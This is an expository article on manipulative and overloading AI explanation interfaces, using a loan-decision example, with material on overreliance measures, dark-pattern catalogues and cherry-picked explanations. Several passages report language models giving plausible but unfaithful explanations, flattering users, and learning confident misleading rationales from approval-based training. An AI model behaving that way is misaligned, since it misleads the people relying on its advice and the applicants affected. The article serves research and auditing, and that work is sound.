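# Manipulative and Overloading Explanation Interfaces in AI Decision Support

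## What an explanation interface is and how its effects are measured

AI decision support is software that assesses a case and recommends what to do, while a person makes the final decision. Lenders use it to judge loan applications, hospitals to support diagnoses and courts to inform bail decisions. Many of these tools have an explanation interface, the part that shows the user reasons for the recommendation. It is usually meant to help the user notice when the AI is wrong, but skilfully chosen or worded reasons can lead people to accept bad advice, and long or confusing ones can lead them to stop reading. Providers sometimes intend these effects and sometimes cause them by accident.

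A bank employee who decides on consumer loans might use a tool that computes a risk score for each applicant and recommends approval or refusal. If the tool shows nothing else, the employee has a black-box recommendation. Usually it also gives a reason, such as "existing debt is high for this income", which the employee may or may not weigh against the file before deciding. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents a toolkit of explanation methods, describes the same arrangement, where a loan officer typically makes the final decision and uses the explanation to inform it.

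An algorithm generates a raw explanation, and an interface then presents it (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025, *Explanation User Interfaces*, a review of the field). Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu (2024), in *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated*, distinguish the two as what to explain and how to explain it. They add that almost every explainable system has such an interface, even if no one deliberately designed it. Of the 53 publications they surveyed, about 85% evaluated the system with people, but only 28% studied the users and their work beforehand.

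### What the reasons look like

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested several common explanation formats in one loan-approval task. Each of the 288 participants used a single format and decided on eight test applications, each described by eleven attributes such as income and loan amount.

The most common format is feature attribution, which shows how much each input raised or lowered the output. Cau and Spano drew it as bars, with length showing the size of each contribution and colour showing its direction. They computed the contributions with SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The contributions add up to the difference between an applicant's score and the average score. If the average is 60 and the applicant scores 31, the contributions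 must sum to −29, for example −20 for existing debt, −14 for late payments and +5 for income.

Such a chart describes one applicant, but readers can easily read more into it. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) used a similar credit-scoring chart and asked participants, among other things, whether a better payment record would also raise other applicants' scores, which a chart of one applicant's score cannot show.

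A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) compared counterfactuals with SHAP feature rankings, using a simulated decision system and real data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender. SHAP ranked the loan amount as the most important feature in all four refusals, but the ranking did not show what would have to be different for the applicants to get credit. One applicant had asked for $28,000. According to a counterfactual, the system would have approved that amount if the applicant's income and credit history had not been below average. An employee who saw only the SHAP ranking would probably have suggested a smaller loan.

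Similar cases are a third format. Cau and Spano showed the three past applicants closest to the current one, together with the AI's prediction for each. The reader has to work out the reason for the current prediction by comparing the cases. In *Towards Responsible AI* (2022), a loan officer compared a refused application with an approved one, saw that the refused loan was much larger, and concluded that the amount was probably one of the main reasons. The officer may have been right, but two applications usually differ in several ways at once, and comparing them by eye cannot show which differences affected the decision.

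If the input is an image or text, the interface can overlay a heat map that marks the pixels or words that most affected the model's output. At the bank, one line of a scanned payslip might be highlighted in red. The colour shows the employee which line mattered, but not how the model used it.

Many tools add a confidence figure, which shows how sure the AI is but gives no reason. Cau and Spano found that people followed the AI significantly more often when it displayed high confidence, and found the decision easier. Among the eight applications in their test set, the AI was right on two of the four with high confidence and three of the four with low confidence. The researchers had deliberately included many errors, so these results don't reflect the model's usual accuracy, but participants still relied on a figure that was slightly misleading in these cases.

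Newer tools offer a rationale, which is a justification in ordinary language, usually written by a language model and often citing documents such as a bank statement or the lending policy. The rationale may not come from the system that made the recommendation. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 justify a separate statistical model's predictions about people's incomes and about reoffending. GPT-4 received the case and the prediction but had no access to the model's workings, and it had to explain how each feature could support the prediction. The instructions gave the study's aim as "enhancing human trust in AI system advice through reasonable explanations". Li and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting text may not reflect the actual basis for the model's prediction. In their first experiment, with 284 people, these texts did not significantly change accuracy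 or reliance.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to its reader. Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant mainly because of a postal code, but the rationale on the screen cites irregular income. The employee checks the payslips, finds that the income is irregular, and agrees with the refusal without learning anything about its cause. If the screen had named the postal code, the explanation would have been faithful, and the employee would have had the information needed to overrule a bad decision.

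Plausibility also depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) notes that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. The paper describes language models' explanations of their own answers as highly plausible but questionably faithful. A model writes the explanation by the same process as the answer and has no separate access to how it produced the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Models tend to agree with their users too, which makes their explanations more welcome but no more accurate.

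A common test of faithfulness removes the features that an explanation names and checks whether the output changes. If the bank's tool still refuses the applicant after someone deletes the income data, income was probably not the reason. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that this test works badly on language models because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, deleting a comma can change the result, and a model may answer from general knowledge when the relevant words are gone. More fundamentally, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out that there is no known true explanation to compare with.

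However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour. This held for every model tested, so the explanations do carry information about how a model decides. For the best models, they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that were otherwise wrong. About two thirds stayed wrong, and the bank employee cannot tell whether the explanation on the screen is one that helps.

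### Dark patterns, manipulation and overload

A dark pattern is an interface design meant to get users to act in the provider's interest and against their own. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010 and founded a website to collect examples, now at deceptive.design (Deceptive Patterns, *Dr Harry Brignull*). His blog post introducing the idea, *Dark Patterns* (2010), explains that dark patterns are made with care and a good grasp of psychology, unlike ordinary bad design, which comes from laziness or mistakes. *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (Gray, Kou and colleagues, 2018) analysed a collection of examples from practitioners and sorted them into five categories: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2019) then applied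 these categories to explanations.

The idea comes from consumer settings and needs some adjustment for decision support, because the bank employee is not buying anything. A vendor may still gain if employees accept recommendations quickly and rarely complain, while the mistakes harm the bank and its applicants.

Persuasion gives the employee relevant reasons that they can check and reject, whereas manipulation gets their agreement by bypassing their judgement, for instance by omitting an embarrassing factor or making it tedious to refuse the advice. Error can lead to the same bad decision without anyone intending it, and an unintended harmful effect of an explanation is called an explainability pitfall. The technique alone does not show which of these has happened. Coyne (2022), in *Designed to confuse*, quotes Gray and colleagues' remark that many persuasive strategies, and even dark patterns,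 "can be used for good or ill". For example, a designer may list only three factors to keep the summary short or to hide a fourth. Since the designer's intent is rarely visible on the screen, experiments mostly measure how the display affects decisions.

Overload depends on how much information an explanation contains and how it is presented. Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task or display demands. Information overload begins when more information makes a person's decisions worse or makes the person stop reading. An honest explanation can reach that point quickly. Three similar applicants with eleven attributes each add 33 values to the employee's screen, and Cau and Spano highlighted the values that differed to limit the effort. They measured the load by asking participants to rate the difficulty of the task from 1 to 7. This rating measures how hard the task felt but doesn't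 show whether the participant read the explanation.

### Measuring reliance

Explanations like those the bank's tool computes add no information to what is already in the application and the recommendation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that such an explanation cannot improve the expected result of an ideal decision-maker, one who sees all the inputs and knows exactly how they relate to the outcome. The proof does not cover a rationale that cites new documents, because that brings in new information. An explanation may help real employees use information they would otherwise miss, but its value then depends on how they react to it. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies in which explanations brought no significant improvement in decisions.

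Two rates describe how people react. Li and colleagues define them as follows:

- Overreliance = wrong recommendations that the user follows ÷ all wrong recommendations
- Underreliance = correct recommendations that the user rejects ÷ all correct recommendations

The rate at which people follow wrong advice can rise sharply while overall accuracy stays the same, because that rate counts only the cases the tool gets wrong. Suppose the bank's tool is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without reasons, employees follow it in 75% of its correct cases and 40% of its wrong ones. With persuasive reasons, they follow it in 85% of its correct cases and 80% of its wrong ones. Employees decide correctly in 72 of the 100 cases either way.

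| | Without reasons | With persuasive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a correct recommendation (of 80) | 60 | 68 |
| Rejects a wrong recommendation (of 20) | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 72 |
| Underreliance | 25% | 15% |
| Overreliance | 40% | 80% |
| Follows the AI overall (of 100) | 68 | 84 |

Overreliance has doubled, and employees now catch 4 of the tool's 20 mistakes instead of 12, but an evaluation that reported only accuracy would show no effect. In both conditions, the bank would have done better by accepting every recommendation, with 80 correct decisions.

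The tie at 72 also depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the share of correct decisions is *p* × (1 − underreliance) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − overreliance). At *p* = 0.9, the persuasive reasons would raise the share of correct decisions from 73.5% to 78.5%. At *p* = 0.6, perhaps after an economic shock that makes the old loan data a poor guide, the same persuasive reasons would lower it from 69% to 59%.

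In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) work out this relation in general and add a comparison with people who cannot tell good advice from bad. Someone who followed 84% of the recommendations at random would be right in about 70 of the 100 cases. The employees with persuasive reasons are right in 72, which is barely better. Those without reasons are also right in 72, but they follow only 68% of the recommendations. Following that share at random would give about 61 correct decisions, so these employees can tell good advice from bad to some extent. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise separates how often people follow the AI from how well they distinguish the cases.

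In many studies, researchers have instead asked users how much they trust the system. Trust is an attitude to the system as a whole, whereas reliance is what a person does in a particular case. Schoeffer and colleagues call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, an employee with forty files to clear by evening may follow a tool they have little confidence in. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adds that people may trust a system simply because it agrees with them. In the bank, trust ratings might well rise after the vendor adds persuasive reasons, but they would not show the 16 wrong recommendations that employees now accept. Trust ratings are still worth collecting to record how people feel about a tool, but they cannot replace the two rates.

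Even the rates can't separate influence from coincidence, because an employee who agrees with the AI may have reached the same conclusion alone. Most researchers therefore have participants decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise their answer. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It lets researchers measure how often people abandon a wrong first answer for correct advice, and how often they keep a correct answer against wrong advice. But it loses some realism. Schoeffer and colleagues object that people may cling to their first answer, and that in many workplaces employees see the AI's score as soon as they open the file, without giving an answer first. Twenty of the 22 studies also relied on novices, often crowd workers, whose habits may differ from those of someone who handles loan files every day.

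## Catalogues of manipulative and overloading designs

Much of the writing on harmful explanation interfaces catalogues designs that could mislead users or stop them from reading. Later authors still build on a catalogue by Chromik and colleagues, which is based on Gray and colleagues' five categories. Chromik and colleagues argue that companies have motives for such designs, because explanations cost money to build and honest ones may hurt a firm's reputation or help its competitors. A legal duty to explain would not remove these motives, and Chromik and colleagues expected it to produce something like the tedious cookie settings on many websites.

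The catalogue has fifteen examples, some of which work through wording and others through layout:

- Nagging interrupts people who want an explanation or more control. A navigation app might offer to choose the route itself, with buttons for "OK" and "Not now" but none for "No". A click on "Why was this recommended to me?" might open the advertiser's page along with the explanation.
- Obstruction makes an explanation so hard to find or understand that people give up. Information overload, used as a tactic, means a text so long or technical that people skip it, as they skip licence agreements. Nebulous prioritization means naming only some factors, introduced by a vague phrase such as "based on factors such as", which can hide a sensitive one like family status. Nested details spreads the full explanation over many links. A provider could also bury explanations in the profile settings, or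 make users switch them on separately for every product category.
- Sneaking uses the explanation for some other purpose. In explanation marketing, an online shop explains a recommendation by promoting further products. A survey about the quality of an explanation could collect data that the company then uses elsewhere.
- Interface interference steers people away from the explanation. An example is the unfavorable default, where a robo-advisor (an automated investment service) preselects "hide explanations" at sign-up and presents this as a tidier screen. An explanation might also cover the content that the user came for, or a booking site might start a countdown as soon as someone opens one.
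- Forced action makes the user do something first. In forced dismissal, users of a robo-advisor have to close the explanation to see the result underneath, and the system takes this as a wish never to see explanations again. A shop might reveal its reasons only after the customer has ordered, or demand personal data in return for a specific explanation.

These designs are imagined. Chromik and colleagues drew mock-ups of a few but tested none, and most of the examples involve a consumer using a website or app. Later research has largely kept this focus on consumers. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) reviewed 27 articles on the subject, of which only two dealt with decision support.

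### Three of the designs at the bank

Advertising would be of little use in a loan tool because the bank employee isn't buying anything, but several other designs would work well. In Chromik and colleagues' example of nebulous prioritization, a system assesses an applicant's creditworthiness but gives the employee only an "incontestable subset of reasons", to protect the company's reputation. If the applicant's postal code weighed heavily, the screen might still read "Refusal recommended, based on factors such as existing debt and late payments". The sentence is true, and the employee can confirm both factors in the file, which makes it harder to suspect that a third is missing.

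With nested details, the first screen would show the words "credit history" next to a button for accepting the recommendation, while the contributions of the individual inputs would be three links away. An employee with forty files could accept every recommendation with forty clicks, but would need an extra 20 minutes to read all the contributions if reaching and reading them took 30 seconds per file.

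In forced dismissal, an explanation would open on top of the applicant's file. When the employee closes this explanation to read the income figures, the tool stops showing any. From then on the employee gets recommendations without explanations, although the vendor can truthfully say that the tool offers explanations.

Most of the fifteen designs keep the reader from seeing the explanation or make it tiresome to read. Few change its content, and none resembles a fluent rationale with invented reasons, which language models can now write for every case. Newer catalogues include more designs in which the explanation itself misleads. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) lists fabrication alongside concealment and manipulation. Ibrahim and colleagues add explanations that sound more certain than the underlying output, and highlighting that draws attention away from a troubling factor.

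### Explainability pitfalls and the robot study

Explanations can also mislead people without anyone intending it. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) introduced the term "explainability pitfall" for such cases, which include people misplacing their trust or overestimating what the AI can do. Its main example is an experiment from *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024).

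Participants imagined that they were space explorers trapped in a dome and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch them food. The robots performed the same sequence of actions and differed only in how they "thought out loud". One gave a reason for each action, one only announced the action, and one displayed numbers. These numbers were Q-values, which are learned estimates of how useful each available action is in the current situation. The robot's software always picked the action with the highest value. The researchers did not tell participants what the numbers were or which action each one belonged to.

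People with and without a background in AI both thought the numerical robot was intelligent, but for different reasons. Those with a background associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking. They considered this robot more intelligent even though they found it the least understandable, and one of them wrote that math had an "aura of intelligence". Many expected to act on the numbers later, but Q-values do not show why one action scores higher than another, so they would not help anyone find the cause of a failure. People without a background in AI were impressed because they could not understand the numbers, and they never expected to use them. Ehsan and colleagues found that the group with AI training was more inclined to overtrust the numbers. The researchers had included the numbers only as a baseline and had not anticipated these reactions.

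The numbers were faithful because they determined what the robot did. An accurate explanation can therefore still mislead readers who cannot interpret it and take its technical form as a sign of quality. If the bank's tool printed raw model outputs beside each score, those outputs might impress an experienced analyst as much as a trainee.

The experiment did not test whether either would then accept more bad advice. Participants watched videos of robots that they could not control and that completed the task without failure, so the experiment measured impressions and overreliance could not occur. Ehsan and Riedl (2024) acknowledge in *Explainability pitfalls*, the journal version of their paper, that a pitfall does not always lead to harm and that researchers cannot yet predict when it will.

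### Intent as the dividing line

Ehsan and Riedl distinguish pitfalls from dark patterns by intent, and the 2026 workshop MIRAGE (*Misleading Impacts Resulting from AI Generated Explanations*) uses the same criterion. It is easy enough to apply to a designer who sets out to deceive or one who makes an honest mistake, but harder to apply when someone discovers a mistake and benefits from it.

Suppose the vendor of the loan tool adds raw model outputs to the screen for transparency. Usage data then show that employees accept more recommendations, and the team keeps the outputs because higher adoption helps sales. In 2021, Ehsan and Riedl wrote that people can turn a pitfall into a dark pattern by setting the trap intentionally, which this team did not do. Their 2024 version comes closer to covering the case because it adds that intent can also arise from "perverse incentives", such as putting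 growth and adoption ahead of responsible conduct. Tekkesinoglu places such behaviour in a grey area between accident and deception, in which people wilfully ignore an explanation method's known limits or exploit them when the opportunity arises.

Higher acceptance does no harm if employees are just following more of the correct recommendations, so the team would have to measure overreliance to know whether the increase is harmful. Condemning vendors only for harm they knowingly cause therefore gives them a reason not to measure overreliance.

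Ibrahim and colleagues avoid this problem by judging a design only by its effects, because they consider designers' intentions subjective and hard to establish. This criterion works better for deciding what to fix, but the same design can be judged differently at different banks. In the earlier example, the same persuasive reasons improved decisions when the AI was accurate and worsened them when it was less accurate. Anyone who applies the criterion therefore has to name the setting and the alternative design used for comparison.

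A model trained on user approval is harder to classify. Suppose employees give a thumbs-up to each rationale they find helpful, and the vendor trains the model to produce more like it. If employees tend to reward confident, fluent rationales, these become more common whether or not they are faithful. No designer has written a misleading sentence, and perhaps nobody at the vendor has read one. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) makes the general point that manipulative model outputs, unlike most traditional dark patterns, can emerge from training without anyone intending them.

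Researchers have applied the term "dark patterns" to these outputs anyway. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), the benchmark DarkBench identified dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. These were chatbot conversations, so the figure is weak evidence about rationales in decision tools. A benchmark can assess only what a model writes, so this use of the term no longer depends on intent.

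Someone still chose approval as the training target. The vendor could have rewarded rationales that helped employees catch wrong recommendations, and once it learns that popular rationales are often misleading, it is in the same position as the team that kept the numbers. In both cases, the effect on decisions is the better guide to whether the design should change. For assigning blame, it is more practical to ask what the provider measured and how it responded than to look for a motive, because company records can show the measurements and the response but rarely the motive.

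### Long and short explanations

Chromik and colleagues concede that, under their catalogue, even a designer with good intentions has no safe choice about how much to show. A machine-learning model may use hundreds of inputs. Listing them all produces the long text that the catalogue classifies as information overload, while listing only some may give the user a distorted picture of the system, which the catalogue also counts as a dark pattern. Chromik and colleagues leave it to future studies to find out which explanations help users most.

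Suppose an applicant scores 31 where the average is 60, and the bank's model has 200 inputs. The screen lists the three largest contributions, which are existing debt (−8), late payments (−5) and loan amount (−4). Together they account for 17 of the 29 points between the applicant's score and the average. Ranking by size can hide the combined effect of related inputs, even though it seems neutral. For example, three of the unlisted inputs might be the postal code, local house prices and the local default rate, which all describe the applicant's neighbourhood. If each lowers the score by 2 points, none of them makes the list, but together they lower it by 6, more than the late payments do.

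The designer can fix some of this with small changes. A line reading "197 other inputs: −12" would show the employee that the list is incomplete, and grouping related inputs before ranking them would move the neighbourhood into second place. The designer could also use progressive disclosure, which shows a short explanation first and the details on request. This resembles nested details, but the most important facts should be on the first screen and the rest should be easy to reach. It may not save much effort, though. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, report that it did not reliably reduce cognitive load in their experiment with 32 people.

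The designer still has to know which facts are important enough for the first screen. Asking users which version satisfies them most is risky, because a satisfying explanation may be deceptive. *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) investigates the danger that research into what people find satisfying can be exploited for deception.

A more useful test is whether an omitted fact would have changed the employee's decision. The bank could take past applications with known outcomes and show one group of employees the three-item list and another the same list plus the neighbourhood. If the second group follows fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones, the short list was misleading. If both groups decide alike, the omission did little harm to these decisions, though it may still matter for fairness to applicants. Such trials could settle the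 dilemma for particular omissions, but the bank would need a new trial whenever the model or the type of loan changed.

### Selling advertising space beside explanations

A provider might also choose explanations for the revenue they bring in. Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, propose selling the space next to an explanation to advertisers. They suspect that consumers rarely receive explanations because companies have found no way to profit from providing them. Under the proposal, a bank that refuses an applicant sends a counterfactual explanation to an "explanation platform", where advertisers bid for the space in an automated auction lasting no more than a tenth of a second. The applicant then sees the explanation next to the winner's advertisement, perhaps for a debt consolidation firm, and the bank receives part of the revenue. Chromik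 and colleagues had already listed much the same idea as a dark pattern called explanation marketing.

Greene and colleagues call their proposal a double-edged sword and simulated how lenders might abuse it. A single refusal usually has several valid counterfactual explanations, so a bank could choose the one that attracts the highest bids. It could also add a needless change to an explanation, such as telling an applicant to change two things when one would be enough. The researchers call this a "spam explanation". The advice would still work in most cases, so the bank could deny having deceived anyone.

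For the simulation, the researchers trained a credit model on a public German dataset and generated explanations for 330 applicants. They assumed advertisers would pay ten times as much for four of the inputs, including housing and employment, as for the others. They then scaled the results up to an estimated 75.5 million credit card applications a year in the United States.

| Lender's strategy | Advertising revenue per year | Increase |
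|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | $4.5 million | – |
| Prefer explanations with expensive inputs | $9.4 million | 110% |
| Add a needless expensive input | $11.2 million | 151% |
| Refuse more applicants | $14.7 million | 229% |
| Add a needless input and refuse more applicants | $45.1 million | 907% |

The large percentages depend heavily on the assumed tenfold price difference, and the sums are small for a whole national market. Refusing more applicants brings in an extra $10.3 million, or about 14 cents per application. Greene and colleagues note that this leaves out what the lender loses by turning away good borrowers. If the stricter policy turned away just one good customer per hundred applications, and that customer would have brought in more than $14, the lender would be worse off. Choosing or padding explanations doesn't require turning away good borrowers, so these are the more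 likely abuses. An employee who passed the explanation on to the applicant could not tell that advertisers' bids had determined which one appeared on the screen.

### Uses and limits of a catalogue

Anik and Bunt surveyed pitfalls more broadly in a scoping review, which maps what researchers have written on a topic. They searched for phrases such as "harms of AI explanations", followed citations in both directions, and sorted the pitfalls into two groups. The first group is effects on users, such as poorly calibrated trust, overreliance, high cognitive load, misinterpretation and frustration. The second is faults in the design, including distracting layouts, ambiguity, too much information and explanations that give the user nothing to act on. One fault can lead to several effects. For example, excessive detail can raise cognitive load, which may cause frustration, misreading and overreliance.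 The amount of detail came up repeatedly as a possible source of trouble.

*Why Do Explanations Fail?* (2024) instead divides failures into those specific to the system and those specific to the user. Both schemes help a designer work out where to intervene without having to determine anyone's motives.

Neither scheme shows how common the problems are. A review that searches for reports of harm will mostly find harm, and Anik and Bunt do not say how many studies reported each pitfall or how many found none. The organisers of MIRAGE invited evidence of explanations that had no effect, which would help correct this bias. Slow effects are also easy to miss. Forced dismissal, for instance, would cause harm over the weeks after the employee closed the window, but only about a quarter of the articles that Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed addressed long-term effects, and only briefly.

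Catalogues are more useful for planning experiments. Chromik and colleagues recommend comparing a new explanation with a placebo, which looks like an explanation but gives no reason, as well as with no explanation. If employees follow the AI equally often with either explanation, the reasons in the new one probably have little influence on them.

A bank could also use a catalogue as a checklist when it buys a loan tool. It could flag a screen that names only three factors, but it would have to measure how much employees rely on the tool to learn whether the omission matters. Teaching employees to spot the designs may not protect them. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which users who identified a manipulative design still reported that it had influenced them.

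## Why a provider can choose which explanation to give

Many of the designs in the catalogues work without false statements because one output usually has several defensible explanations, and the provider decides which to show. Researchers call the differences between these explanations the disagreement problem, a term from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% had come across it in their daily work.

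### One refusal with several true explanations

Suppose the bank's model adds 60 risk points if an applicant has a short employment history and also lives in a flagged postal code. Either factor alone adds nothing. For an applicant with both, the 60 points lead to a refusal, and the tool could truthfully show the employee any of these explanations:

- Longer employment would have changed the result.
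- Another postal code would have changed the result.
- Short employment and the postal code each contributed 30 points.

The statements about longer employment and another postal code are counterfactual explanations. Both are true because removing either factor removes all 60 points. The equal split is a feature attribution by the Shapley rule, which averages the points a factor adds across every order in which the factors could be added. Short employment adds 0 points if it is added first and 60 if it is added after the postal code, so its share is 30, and the same calculation gives the postal code 30.

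The bank may show whichever explanation embarrasses it least. That is probably the one about employment, because a postal code can be a proxy for ethnicity. The employment explanation also sounds like useful advice and is easy to confirm in the file. None of the three explanations shows that only the combination affects the model's output.

Even the equal split depends on a choice. SHAP measures contributions against a reference group of other applicants, and different groups lead to different shares:

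| Reference group | Short employment | Flagged postal code |
|---|---|---|
| Long employment, unflagged postal codes | 30 | 30 |
| Long employment, flagged postal codes | 60 | 0 |
| Short employment, unflagged postal codes | 0 | 60 |

A bank that compares the applicant with long-employed neighbours can therefore show a chart in which the postal code contributes nothing. The bank might even have an honest reason for this choice, such as wanting to compare people in the same local economy. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found the same effect in a small artificial dataset with two population groups, where changing the reference data moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another.

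Real data produce similar disagreements. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to one model's prediction for one person. One method gave a large share of the attribution to the first of the twelve inputs, while another ranked the ninth highest. In a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each applicant. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) compares several counterfactual methods on one refused applicant in an Australian dataset. One method changed only the bank account entry, another only the entry for other investments, and a third all fourteen inputs, including the applicant's sex.

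The provider also chooses the model. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on the same medical data. The models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a patient for whom both models made the same prediction.

### Who gains from the choice

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that every short explanation gives the decision-maker power, because the decision-maker has to pick a few reasons and withhold the rest. Even a well-meaning lender faces choices that have no neutral answer. To find the smallest change that would have led to approval, the lender must put income and years of employment on a common scale. Suppose an applicant would have been approved with either $8,000 more income or one more year in the job. The extra year is the smaller change if the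 lender treats $5,000 as equal to a year, but the extra income is smaller if the lender treats $10,000 as equal to a year. Barocas and colleagues point out that two lenders could use such different scales just because their training data differ.

Different types of explanation also serve different purposes. American lenders traditionally list the principal reasons for a refusal, and one officially suggested way to find them is to identify the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below average. A counterfactual explanation instead gives the smallest change that would have led to approval. An applicant with a very poor credit history and a slightly low income might be told about credit history under the first method and income under the second. Barocas and colleagues warn that searching for easy changes can conceal that a decision depended mainly on something unchangeable, such as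 race. A designer who leaves out unchangeable inputs because applicants can't act on them could hide discrimination without meaning to.

The lender also decides what outcome the advice should lead to. Earning $5,000 more might qualify an applicant for a loan at a high interest rate, while paying off debt might qualify them for a cheaper one. A lender that earns more from the expensive loan has a reason to mention only the income.

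Goethals and colleagues examine providers who deliberately exploit their freedom to choose an explanation. They could switch to another explanation method, adjust its settings, or rerun a method that involves chance until it gives a convenient result. A bank could hide that its model favours one demographic group. Even with a fair model, it could discriminate by giving applicants it wants easy advice, such as asking for a slightly smaller loan, and telling those it doesn't want to make large changes to their income. Other possible motives include shifting blame after an accident, influencing public opinion, and making a profit, as in the advertising scheme described by Greene and colleagues. Some providers might select explanations for the public good, perhaps to avoid reinforcing stereotypes, but Goethals and colleagues doubt that unregulated companies should make that decision.

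These are scenarios, not observed cases. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) lists cherry-picking among seven faults that can make explanations harmful, and calls for research into how often each occurs.

### Explanations between opposed parties

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative from adversarial contexts. Developers looking for errors in their own model benefit from having many explanations, because each may reveal a different problem. When a bank refuses a loan, however, the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision. The bank can pick an explanation that supports the refusal, and nobody can prove that a different one would have been more correct. Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations computed after a decision are unsuitable for holding the provider to account in adversarial contexts.

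Their argument rests partly on the claim that a complex model generally has no single true reason for a decision. That claim is more convincing for short explanations than for complete ones. In the 60-point example, the sentence "the model adds 60 points when both factors are present" describes the whole rule. But an explanation of hundreds of interacting inputs has to be shortened, and the provider can choose what to leave out.

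The bank employee fits neither context neatly. Bordt and colleagues treat a system's developer and its user as one party because their interests usually align. The vendor and the bank both benefit from accurate scores, but high acceptance rates may benefit only the vendor. Unlike an applicant, who typically sees a single explanation, the employee sees hundreds and may notice that they contradict one another.

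Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, simulated both situations with the records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. They wrote a program to defend any prediction about whether a person would reoffend. It searched combinations of up to three features, such as the current charge and the number of earlier convictions, for groups whose reoffending rate differed significantly from the average. It then showed one group that included the defendant and supported the prediction. The program could not mention race, sex or age. With so many combinations, some groups differ from the average by chance, but anyone who checks the displayed group against public records will still find the difference.

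Zhou and Joachims used the program to defend four prediction systems on 1,235 test cases. One system used the real risk scores, one ranked people by race, one was always right and one guessed at random. They also measured agreement, meaning what share of all the cases that fit a justification received the same prediction.

| System | Cases the program could defend | Agreement without race | Agreement when justifications may use race |
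|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk scores | 92% | 67% | 69% |
| Ranked by race | 88% | 62% | 92% |
| Always right | 92% | 67% | 68% |
| Random | 83% | 50% | 50% |

In 850 of the cases, or about 69%, the program could have generated a justification for either prediction. A defendant who saw only one justification could therefore learn very little about the system from it.

Pooling the cases exposed contradictions, but the system that ranked people by race scored only five points lower on agreement than the real one. Honest explanations also contradict one another when they simplify, so Zhou and Joachims found no obvious threshold separating honest explanations from malicious ones. An employee who notices contradictory reasons has grounds to ask questions but no proof of manipulation.

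Zhou and Joachims got the clearest signal when they took the auditor's role and wrote their own justifications, this time including race. Agreement jumped to 92% for the system that ranked people by race and hardly changed for the others. This test requires only the cases and the predictions, not an explanation from the provider.

The program had more freedom than the bank in the 60-point example because its justifications, though true of past records, did not have to describe the model. The bank's three explanations all described something the model did.

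### Fixed methods, disclosure and outside tests

A regulator, or a bank buying a tool, could narrow this freedom by fixing the explanation method, demanding disclosure or testing the model independently. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, examined how far disclosure helps. They call a counterfactual cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher by the criterion the provider is supposed to follow. In their example using public income data, a provider generates ten counterfactuals per person and avoids any that change sex, marital status or relationship. The provider gives an auditor the model, the method and the random seeds, but lies about the criterion.

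If the provider claims to pick the counterfactual closest to the person's actual data, the auditor can see that closer ones existed. If it claims to pick the one with the fewest changes, many candidates tie, and signs of selection appear in none of the first ten cases and only eight of the first 100. Disclosing the criterion therefore works better when few candidates tie and the auditor checks many cases.

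A provider that has to disclose its procedure can still try several and disclose only the one that gave convenient results. Repeating that procedure shows that it could have produced the explanation, but not what else the provider tried. Cherry-picked explanations also don't necessarily look worse. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs with and without a ban on changing sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the run with the ban needed fewer changes on average.

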